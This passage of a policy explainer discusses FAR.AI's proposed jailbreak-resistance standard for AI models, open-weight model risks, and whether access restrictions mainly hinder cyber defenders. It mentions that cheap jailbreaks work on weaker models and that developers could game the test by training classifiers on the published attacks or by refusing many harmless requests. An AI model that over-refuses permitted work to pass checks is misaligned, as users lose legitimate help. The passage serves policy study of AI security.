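Developers with strong safeguards can't solve the weakest-model problem alone, so FAR.AI has proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes as a set of attacks that any leading model should withstand. The first version covers popular jailbreak techniques and ways of combining them. FAR.AI included only attacks that some developer already defends against in a commercial product, so a company that fails can't blame the limits of current science.

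Governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, use it to decide which models need the most testing, or refer to it in international negotiations. Its simplest benefit would be to block the jailbreaks that take the least effort. Some of the jailbreaks that worked on the weaker models used components a person could find with about fifteen minutes of searching.

FAR.AI doesn't treat a pass as proof of security. A developer could pass by training its classifiers on the published techniques and still be vulnerable to new ones, which may be one reason FAR.AI kept some attacks secret. A skilled tester who adapts to the model's answers, as UK AISI's experts did, might also defeat a system that passes. A developer could also pass by blocking far more harmless requests, so a fair standard would have to measure those refusals too.

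Open-weight models are a bigger problem, because a developer can pass the test with classifiers that protect only the version it hosts. The standard could therefore reduce the risk from Grok 4.5 a lot but the risk from GLM-5.3 very little. If a government refused to buy a failing open-weight model, attackers would still have the copies they already had.

### Do the restrictions mostly burden defenders?

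Saxe draws the opposite lesson from the weakest-model problem, arguing that if attackers can use a capable open-weight model in private, restrictions on closed models mainly keep the best tools from defenders. Saxe would focus on getting AI to defenders and the companies that supply them, even if attackers sometimes reached the closed models too. Those models at least run on private servers, where staff watch for misuse around the clock. Stoica similarly doubts that restricting American developers would stop malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable abilities.

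Restrictions also affect people who study attacks in order to prevent them. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to researchers working on defence, but that academics who study offensive abilities find it much harder to get. They can use open-weight models instead, as Hugging Face did during its break-in, but then they have to work without the strongest models.

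Saxe's main evidence is that defenders had repaired newly discovered flaws much faster than attackers had exploited them. But during that period selected defenders had Mythos-class models and most attackers did not. The restrictions may have contributed to the defenders' lead, so the evidence doesn't show that they were unnecessary. Saxe was also writing in June, when Mythos was offline even for vetted users and the case against the policy was strongest.

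The objection is much weaker in biology, where defenders can't make repairs as quickly. UK AISI's estimate of the gap between open and closed models covers only hacking, so it doesn't show that an attacker could find an equally good substitute for a restricted biology model.

For hacking, a developer could reduce the burden by dropping each restriction once a freely available model has the same skill. Anthropic already intends to do this for the use of Fable 5 to find flaws. By Z.ai's figures, this would now cover many more of the flaws that Anthropic trusted only vetted users to find in June. The case for restricting exploit development is stronger, because Mythos 5 was still well ahead of GLM-5.3 at that task.
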